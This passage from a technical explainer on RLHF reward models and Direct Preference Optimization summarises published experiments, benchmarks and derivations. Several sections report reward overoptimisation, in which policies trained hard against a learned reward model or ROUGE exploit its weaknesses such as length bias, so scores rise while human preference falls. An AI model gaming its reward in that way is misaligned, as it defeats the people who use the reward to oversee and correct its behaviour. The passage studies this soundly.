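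A second test used 30 articles to compare summarisers that only select sentences. The system with the learned reward averaged 2.52 on a scale from 1 to 3, and two systems trained on ROUGE averaged 2.27 and 1.66. The system that averaged 1.66 had the highest ROUGE scores of the three. This test is weaker evidence about the reward itself, because the three systems were built differently. The researchers also gave their own system a bonus for choosing an article's opening sentences, and set the size of the bonus after looking at the summaries.

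Böhm and colleagues stress how little data this took compared with competing systems, which learned from 287,000 articles with reference texts. The comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage in the 20-article test, because the rewriting part had also learned from reference texts and the reward never changed it. The summaries also still contained mistakes. One article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent Floyd Mayweather was late, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

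The researchers distinguished a good reward from a good evaluation metric, so they did not claim to have built a better metric. A metric should order summaries correctly at every level of quality and work for several kinds of summary and text. A reward can specialise in one task, and it mainly needs to separate the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones. The invented metric from earlier, which had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 because it detected one broken translation, would be nearly useless as a reward for choosing among the four usable ones.

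A reward model can order two bad summaries wrongly without harm, as long as it scores both below the good ones. But it must also give low scores to kinds of bad output that no one has rated, as the hundred-output example showed.

### Summaries that people preferred to the authors' own

Stiennon and colleagues worked on a much larger scale and put a lot of effort into getting good judgements. In an earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, the labellers had liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. This time the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The dataset contains 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours to label.

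A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with the reward model wrote summaries that people preferred to the original authors' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did even better, and labellers gave 45% of its summaries the top mark for overall quality, compared with 23% of the original authors' summaries.

Some of this advantage came from length. The policies had learned to write longer summaries, within a limit of 48 tokens, which accounts for about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter policy and its supervised counterpart. After a correction for length, people still preferred that policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries about 65% of the time.

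The experiment doesn't show that comparing summaries is a better use of labellers' time than writing them, because the supervised models were trained on whatever summaries Reddit users had written. The researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality summaries for training.

They also tested what the reward model had learned. When labellers improved a summary with small edits, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 83% of the time, close to the 84% for a separate group of people. When a program swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. However, it was biased towards longer summaries. When the edits shortened the summary, it preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

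ROUGE became less useful as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the policy trained with feedback. The reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time on those pairs.

The reward model also became unreliable when policies were heavily optimised against it. Using an earlier version of the model, the researchers trained policies with different penalties for moving away from the starting model, and asked people to compare the results with the original authors' summaries. With light optimisation, people liked the summaries more. As the policies moved further from the starting model, the reward model predicted continued improvement, but people's preference peaked and then fell. For the most heavily optimised policies, the reward model's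 scores were inversely related to human preferences. In a separate experiment, using ROUGE to select the best of several samples produced the same pattern, but preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

This is the overoptimisation expected from the hundred-output example, and it occurred even though the scorer was trained on people's judgements of similar summaries. Fitting a reward model therefore allows more optimisation before it makes results worse, but doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

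The researchers trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on held-out comparisons. A reward model trained on 8,000 comparisons was therefore only about 3.3 points less accurate than one trained on 64,000. At the same rate, gaining another 3.3 points would take about half a million comparisons. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points. These figures measure the accuracy of the reward model, not the quality of a policy trained on it.

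### InstructGPT: from summaries to instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same three steps to a model that had to do whatever its users asked. A summariser, by contrast, has one task, and its developers can write down what a good summary is. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, and it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. The new prompts came mostly from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. Nearly half asked for original text, and only 4% for a summary.

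Instruction following had no ready-made collection of good answers like the Reddit summaries, so about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which used roughly 13,000 prompts. They also ranked answers to 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model scores the answers at that stage.

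To save time, labellers ranked four to nine answers at once. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. At first the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. With nine answers, each answer occurs in eight comparisons, so one pass trains on it eight times. The researchers then put all comparisons from a prompt into the same training step and averaged their losses, which stopped the overfitting. This also took less computation, because the model processed each answer only once.

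Reinforcement learning on the fitted reward made the model worse at some public tests, including translation from French into English. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this loss by mixing in some of the original training on general text. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

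where $D$ is the collection of general text and $\gamma$ sets how much it counts. The first part is the penalised reward from summarisation, unchanged.

In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3. The figure was 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Labellers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% compared with 41%).

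The reward model accounts for only part of the gain over GPT-3. A good prompt improved GPT-3's answers, fine-tuning on the demonstrations improved them further, and reinforcement learning improved them again.

Whose judgements the reward model learns also matters more when requests are open-ended. Labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. To test whether the reward model had learned only the habits of particular people, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the groups in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The drop is small, but all the labellers had passed the same screening test. Labellers were also instructed to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with other aims during training, but to put truthfulness and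 avoiding harm first in the final evaluation. The reward model had therefore learned a slightly different standard from the one used in the final evaluation.

### Ratings or comparisons?

Böhm and colleagues got slightly better results from comparisons than from ratings, but they derived their comparisons from ratings. A fair test needs people to give both kinds of judgement on the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected such data in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators first rated two chatbot answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, though they could reject both answers as invalid.

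At least three annotators compared most pairs. Before filtering, their agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, then dropped pairs where even these differed widely or averaged out to no preference. This raised kappa to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings. The higher figure doesn't show that comparing is easier than rating, because the filter removed the pairs people found hardest to compare.

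The 7,118 remaining pairs were used to train and validate reward models based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The scores below are from RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They give the share of prompts on which the reward model rates the better answer higher, averaged over four categories.

| How the reward model learned | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
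| Comparisons, plain Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with a margin for strength of preference | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The margin works as in ReMedy. The weighted version multiplies the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a pair in which one answer is "much better" counts as much as three pairs with a slight preference. With this weighting, comparisons did about as well as ratings. The 0.3-point difference is smaller than the sampling error, which is about half a point for a score near 93 on this many prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the judgements matters less than using all the information in them.

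Ratings and comparisons contain partly different information. The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, but when both answers had the same rating, people still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This may be why a model trained on ratings and then on comparisons scored highest. Multiplying the second stage's change to the model's parameters by 1.52 raised its score to 94.1.

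Ratings are also more useful for filtering answers. The rating-based model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4 and keep their meaning, so a developer can discard every answer below 3. The best comparison-based model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and allow no such cut-off.

Wang and colleagues also used the 94.1 model to train a policy, and the choice of training algorithm made a large difference. On Arena Hard, where a language model judges the answers, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 55.7 before training, 58.6 after PPO and 85.0 after REINFORCE. REINFORCE is a simpler method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. DPO on the same comparisons, with no reward model, scored about 53. REINFORCE made the answers about a quarter longer, which can raise a judge's score, but the policy also improved from 38.1 to 57.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0,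 which corrects for length. No people rated the answers in these tests.

### Whether a better score means a better policy

The comparison of formats depends on RewardBench, so it matters whether a reward model that scores high there also trains good policies. Testing this is another case of meta-evaluation, but a harder one, because researchers have to train a policy with each of several reward models and then find out which policy people like best.

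Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), did this with nine reward models, most of which had high scores on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The researchers used the top-ranked answer as the preferred one and drew another at random from the ranking as the rejected one. They trained a separate copy of Llama with DPO on the pairs from each reward model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on these copies and three unmodified Llama models.

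| Reward model that chose the training pairs | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

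Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The best policy would beat the starting model in about 55% of votes, while four of the nine reward models, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced no improvement. RewardBench scores would not have predicted these failures. In Wang and colleagues' list of those scores, Nemotron-4-340B has 92.0 and the larger Skywork model has 93.8, just below the top. Across the nine models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes.

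Frick and colleagues used the votes to find a better predictor, and published the benchmark as Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part contains 16,038 comparisons that Arena users made between answers from 20 chatbots. The other contains 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and 32 attempts at each by the same chatbot. Plain pairwise accuracy on the users' comparisons best predicted the quality of the policy trained with a reward model, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in ranking the 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with that quality.

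Errors on single outputs average out when an evaluator ranks systems, but here they enter the training pairs directly. A reward model's performance in its weakest categories also predicted the votes better than its average performance did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

The correlation of 0.77 rests on only nine reward models. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.95, and that does not account for the researchers having picked the best of many candidate measures. The nine models were also similar in quality, which tends to shrink correlations or even reverse them by chance. Because DPO trained on a fixed set of answers from the starting model, the reward models never scored what the policies wrote later.

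Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) examined this last point in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark uses mostly new prompts from users. In most categories, the reward model must pick the one correct answer from four, rather than the better of two as in the original, so guessing scores 25%. Existing reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. The researchers then had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87.

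Benchmark scores didn't predict the results of PPO nearly as well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies of similar quality, about as good as a model trained with DPO on the same kind of data (which averaged 60.3). Only very weak reward models gave noticeably different results. A mismatch between the reward model and the policy mattered more than the score. The trained policy was much worse if the reward model derived from a different language model or had learned from different prompts, even when the reward model was near the top of the benchmark. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

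Unlike selection, PPO keeps changing the answers the reward model scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains why benchmark accuracy can then be misleading. Benchmark pairs come from a fixed collection, while training pairs come from the current policy, so a reward model's accuracy can be quite different on the two.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the score differences. Malik and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that a reward model trains better policies if its scores for the policy's answers vary enough. The penalty is one reason. With $\beta = 0.05$, training can raise the odds of the better answer by a factor of only 1.2 before the penalty cancels the gain if the scores differ by 0.01, but by a factor of 7.4 if they differ by 0.1. Two reward models that order every pair identically can therefore train very different policies.

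*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had reported much the same pattern a year earlier. Accuracy had a weak positive correlation with the quality of the trained policy, and reward models with similar accuracy led to different results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy wrongly treats all errors as equally harmful. For example, misordering two answers that the policy almost never writes should hardly affect training. Versions of accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm usually predicted policy quality better across three families of language models, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

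*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. How often these models chose the right answer predicted little about the quality of the policies trained with them. A stricter score that also considers whether the stated reasons are sound correlated at 0.95 with policy quality on one benchmark. If that result holds for other models, many reward models pick the right answer for the wrong reason, such as its length, and training then amplifies that reason.

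Benchmarks are still poor at predicting how well reward models will work in use when judgements depend on the individual user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores have a rank correlation of 0.26 with the results of selecting the best of several answers and 0.37 with the results of PPO. For two older benchmarks, the correlations were 0.14 or below.

A reward model can guide a policy well early in training and badly later, so the policy needs to be watched during training however well the reward model scores on benchmarks. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on the verdicts of a reward model of the same size, which reasoned before answering. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from that reward model rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. The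 reference judge is not a person, so this doesn't prove people would have liked the later answers less.

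## Direct Preference Optimization

Training with a reward model takes several networks and a lot of sampling to maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues found a much simpler way to pursue the same objective. A known formula gives the best policy for any reward function, and rearranging it gives the reward function for which a given policy is best. A developer can therefore fit the policy directly to people's comparisons, as if it were the reward model.

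Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) came out in May 2023. According to Lambert, developers needed a few months to find suitable data and settings, especially very low learning rates. They then used DPO and its variants in training many well-known models, including Zephyr, Llama 3 and Nemotron 4.

### Deriving the loss

For an input $x$, the penalised objective from the previous section is to maximise

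$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x, y)\right]$$

Now define a distribution that reweights the starting model's outputs by their reward:

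$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right] - \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is 0 only when the two are identical. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

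Suppose the starting model can produce only two translations, "I gave my usual talk" with a probability of 40% and "I thought my usual talk" with 60%. Their rewards are 1.2 and 0.2, as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The reweighted values are $0.4 \times e^{2.4} = 4.41$ and $0.6 \times e^{0.4} = 0.90$, so $Z$ is about 5.30. The best policy produces the first translation 83% of the time and the second 17%.

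A real language model has far too many possible outputs for anyone to compute $Z$, which is why developers turn to sampling and reinforcement learning. DPO gets around the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input. Since $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both outputs, it cancels:

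$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In the example, the two terms are $0.5 \log(0.83/0.4) = 0.37$ and $0.5 \log(0.17/0.6) = -0.63$. These are not the original rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, but they also differ by 1, so the predicted preference is still 73%.

The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and looks for the parameters that make the collected comparisons most probable. The loss for one comparison is

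$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the loss for an ordinary reward model, except that it uses the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$, in place of the reward model's score.

### One update

When training begins, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the log-ratio is later +2 for the preferred output and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred output is then 7.4 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model, and the rejected output is 0.37 times as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$, the predicted preference is 57% and the loss is about 0.55.

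The next update follows the gradient

$$-\beta\, \sigma(-\text{margin})\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

Training steps against this gradient, which raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. The gradient's weight is $0.1 \times 0.43 = 0.043$. If the step moves the log-ratios to 2.1 and −1.1, the margin grows to 0.32 and the loss falls from 0.554 to 0.546. If the original log-ratios were swapped, the weight would be 0.057, so pairs that the policy misorders get more weight. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

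A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model. A predicted preference of 73% requires a margin of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, that means raising the odds of the preferred output over the rejected one by a factor of 7.4, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. Spread over 100 tokens, the larger factor is an increase of only roughly 10% per token.

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −3 and −6 also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.55, although the preferred output is then 20 times less probable than at the start. According to Lambert, one of DPO's core problems is that training often lowers the probability of both outputs, and lowers that of the rejected one more. The lost probability has to go to other outputs, which the comparisons contain no information about.

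### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO removes the separate reward model, the value function and all sampling during training. It needs only the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to existing outputs. Because the starting model never changes, a developer can compute its probabilities before training, which Lambert says halves peak memory use.

DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and its weaknesses. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) point out in *DPL* that when everyone prefers the same output in a pair, the loss pushes the probability of the rejected output towards zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. The IPO variant replaces the loss with the squared distance between the log-ratio gap and a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5, and the loss penalises any larger gap. Other variants address disagreement between people. EM-DPO, for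 example, estimates several types of preference instead of averaging them into one (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*).

The policy also serves as a reward model, hence the subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Anyone with access to the policy and the starting model can use the implicit reward to score a new output.

Finally, DPO depends heavily on the collected preference pairs. Its derivation assumes that the outputs in these pairs were sampled from the starting model. If they came from another system, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred outputs, so that it at least resembles the source of the data. Plain DPO also doesn't use new outputs from the policy during training, whereas a reward model can score them, though sometimes incorrectly.

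### The original experiments and their human check

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance from the starting model, even compared with PPO trained on the classifier's scores. Both methods optimise the same objective, so the difference reflects how well each one optimises it.

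The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 judged the summaries against reference summaries. At their best settings, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. DPO was also less sensitive to how randomly the policy sampled words. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

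The third task used 170,000 dialogues with a chatbot, published by the AI company Anthropic. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the preferred answers in the data. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weak here because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base model. As a stand-in, they used the best of 128 answers, chosen by a reward model, and DPO did about as well as this method.

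Since GPT-4 had judged both tasks, they asked volunteers to repeat some of the summary comparisons. Each row gives the share of comparisons won against PPO at its best setting:

| Summaries from | People | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, prompt that mentions conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| The fine-tuned starting model | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO with very random sampling | 17% | 13% | 12% |

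People preferred DPO, and with 272 responses, the 95% confidence interval for the share who preferred it runs from about 52% to 64%. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for people because in the DPO comparison it agreed with them 67% to 70% of the time, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because a judge can match individual verdicts as well as a second person would and still be biased between two systems. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 had the higher agreement, 70%, but picked the wrong winner because it favored long, repetitive summaries more than people did. The researchers used the other prompt for their main results, which was the right choice for summaries, but they did not compare GPT-4's verdicts with people's for the dialogues.

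### Whether DPO learns from people

The DPO loss can be used with preference labels from people or models, because it depends on which output was preferred but not on who or what chose it. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, people labelled the summaries and dialogues, while a sentiment classifier labelled the film reviews. UltraFeedback, a dataset that many DPO studies train on, contains scores from GPT-4 rather than from people.

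In translation, the judge is often a metric. Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, wanted a better translator from English into Slovene and considered human annotation too slow and expensive. They had two 9-billion-parameter models translate Wikipedia and news articles, and built about 35,000 pairs without any annotators:

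| How the program chose the winner | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| CometKiwi scores differed by more than 0.05 | 55% |
| One translation was in the wrong language | 22% |
| It added an unwanted opening such as "Slovene translation:" to the rejected copy | 20% |
| One translation was less than half as long as the source | 3% |

DPO on these pairs cut the share of Wikipedia articles that came out in the wrong language or badly truncated from 13% to 0.8%. This improvement is convincing, since a language check and a length check measure those faults directly. The evidence for finer improvements in quality is weaker. The average COMET score rose from 0.698 to 0.735, but more than half of the training pairs had been chosen with a metric from the same family. On SloBench, a public benchmark with hidden reference translations, BLEU rose only from 27.7 to 28.1. EuroLLM, the other model that had supplied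 translations, still scored higher there, at 29.3, although its COMET score was clearly lower. Vajda and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's texts were too short to show the benefit. Metric interference would also explain the difference, and no people rated the translations.

They chose DPO partly because a reward model trained on synthetic data would add noise. But CometKiwi is already a quality estimator fitted to human ratings, so DPO only saved them from fitting a second one.

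*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) compared such labels with human judgements. Annotators scored 200 metric-labelled pairs of English-to-Spanish translations without knowing which translation the metrics had chosen. They scored the metrics' choice higher in 112 pairs, the rejected translation higher in 66, and both equally in 22. Excluding ties, they agreed with the metrics 63% of the time. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because annotators often disagree with each other about single translations. Annotators also rated the trained system above its baseline, so labels of this quality can still be useful.

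Consistent errors in preference labels are a bigger worry than noise. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) compared five kinds of translation, including an official one by humans. CometKiwi scored Google Translate highest and the official translation lowest, which did not match the human rankings. One possible reason is that the official translators had added short explanations for international readers. If so, and a developer labelled such pairs with CometKiwi, DPO would train the policy to avoid these deliberate additions.

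### Implicit rewards as scorers

Researchers disagree about whether DPO loses anything by skipping the reward model. One way to test this is to use the DPO policy as an implicit reward model and compare its accuracy with that of an explicitly trained one. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both on the same comparisons, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the same dataset, where the explicit reward model did better in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, it did better in 95%. The differences were modest, with the implicit reward model's accuracy dropping by 3% on average and 7% at most.

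Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the gap to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, raising one lowers others. Suppose that after "I", the policy gives "gave" a probability of 40%, "thought" 30% and "delivered" 20%. An update that raises "gave" to 73% and cuts "thought" to 7% also lowers "delivered" to about 13%. The implicit reward of "I delivered my standard speech" therefore falls, although it is a good translation and nobody rejected it.

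In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, while the implicit models were right only 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

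Larger tests on UltraFeedback with six language models showed the same result, but less strongly. Explicit reward models did better when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish. Implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were not part of the training goal. This partly qualifies Lin and colleagues' finding, since a new dataset can differ in its subject, its wording or both.

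Razin and colleagues found evidence against others' suggestion that implicit rewards do worse because the policy has to learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit reward model, even though the policy could not write a single correct route.

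A weaker scorer matters most when a developer uses it to label new outputs. In iterative DPO, the policy generates new answers, a reward function labels them, and training continues on the resulting pairs. Lin and colleagues tried this with a 2-billion-parameter model. After the first round of DPO, its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.1%. Two more rounds raised this to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward. A developer who runs DPO once and keeps the policy never uses the implicit reward to label outputs, so for them the accuracy gap is only indirect evidence.

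### Whether the policies are worse

On paper, DPO and reward-model training lead to the same policy. The proof assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities whatever to the possible outputs, which no real network can. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens with unlimited data when one network or the other falls short:

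| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy network can express the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods are equally good |
| Yes | No | Reward-model training is as good or better |
| No | Yes | DPO is as good or better |
| No | No | Either can win |

The third row is a realistic case. InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies with up to 175 billion, so the reward model could well have been the bottleneck.

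*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how DPO can fail when the policy is too limited to fit the true rewards. In one example, outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and are equally probable at first. The policy has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can favour A only by making B less likely. Almost all the comparisons are between A and C, so DPO sets $\theta$ to reproduce the reward gap of 1 between them. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of A rises to 67%, while C falls to 24% and B, the best output, falls to 9%. The average reward drops from 2.00 to 1.85.

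Training on the true rewards would have moved $\theta$ in the opposite direction, even though no verdict in this example is biased. More data of the same kind would not help. Language models have billions of parameters rather than one, but they also cannot set every output's probability separately, so the result can depend on which pairs people happened to compare. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss to account for what the policy cannot express. It predicted held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

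A reward model can have another advantage when data is limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. From $n$ comparisons, a reward model designed to look for few relevant features has an error of order $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. With 5 relevant features out of 1,000, these are about $35/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) similarly argues that if good answers are easier to recognise than to write, fitting a simple reward model first narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward. This is compatible with the experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, which measured how accurately implicit rewards score answers, not how good the resulting policies are.

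Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO rewards a model for favouring the preferred output more than the starting model did, even if it still favours the rejected one. In the worked update, the odds of the preferred output rose by a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$. If the starting model had made the rejected output 100 times as probable as the preferred one, the rejected output would still be 5 times as probable after the update, even though the loss had fallen. Yang and colleagues add constraints to reward-model training to rule this out. The objection is fair, but it isn't specific to DPO, because the formula for the best policy has the same property. A strong enough penalty would therefore produce the same outcome even with a perfect reward model.

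Experiments support neither side completely. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) trained policies on Anthropic's dialogues with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs no value function. As the DPO policy moved away from the starting model, it became steadily better at ordering held-out pairs, but its win rate against the starting model peaked and then fell. For the GRPO policy, the reward model's score and the win rate rose together over the whole range tested. At equal distances close to the starting model, however, DPO had the higher win rate. These results are consistent with collected comparisons being a good guide only near the outputs people judged. They also mean that accuracy on held-out pairs is a bad signal for when to stop DPO.

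Lambert concludes from several controlled comparisons that reinforcement learning beats DPO by a small margin, but that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of method. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm can also matter more than the choice between reinforcement learning and DPO. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, REINFORCE beat PPO by far more than PPO beat DPO.

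Much of DPO's disadvantage arguably comes from training on old pairs, and collecting verdicts on the policy's new outputs would fix this. This online form of DPO helps in many settings. Shi and colleagues prove that it can beat both alternatives when the two networks are equally limited, but that it cannot always close the gap when only the policy is limited. Online DPO is also more complicated than the original method, because the policy has to generate text during training and a person or an automatic system has to judge it.

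### What a comparison leaves out

DPO uses only which answer in a pair was preferred, so it ignores how good each answer is and how much they differ. Suppose annotators rate three pairs of answers on a scale from 1 to 10, giving 9 and 8 to the first pair, 9 and 2 to the second, and 3 and 2 to the third. DPO trains on all three pairs in the same way. It pushes down the answer rated 8 as readily as one rated 2, and pushes up the answer rated 3. According to Nath and colleagues, GPT-4 rated the two answers about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback's pairs.

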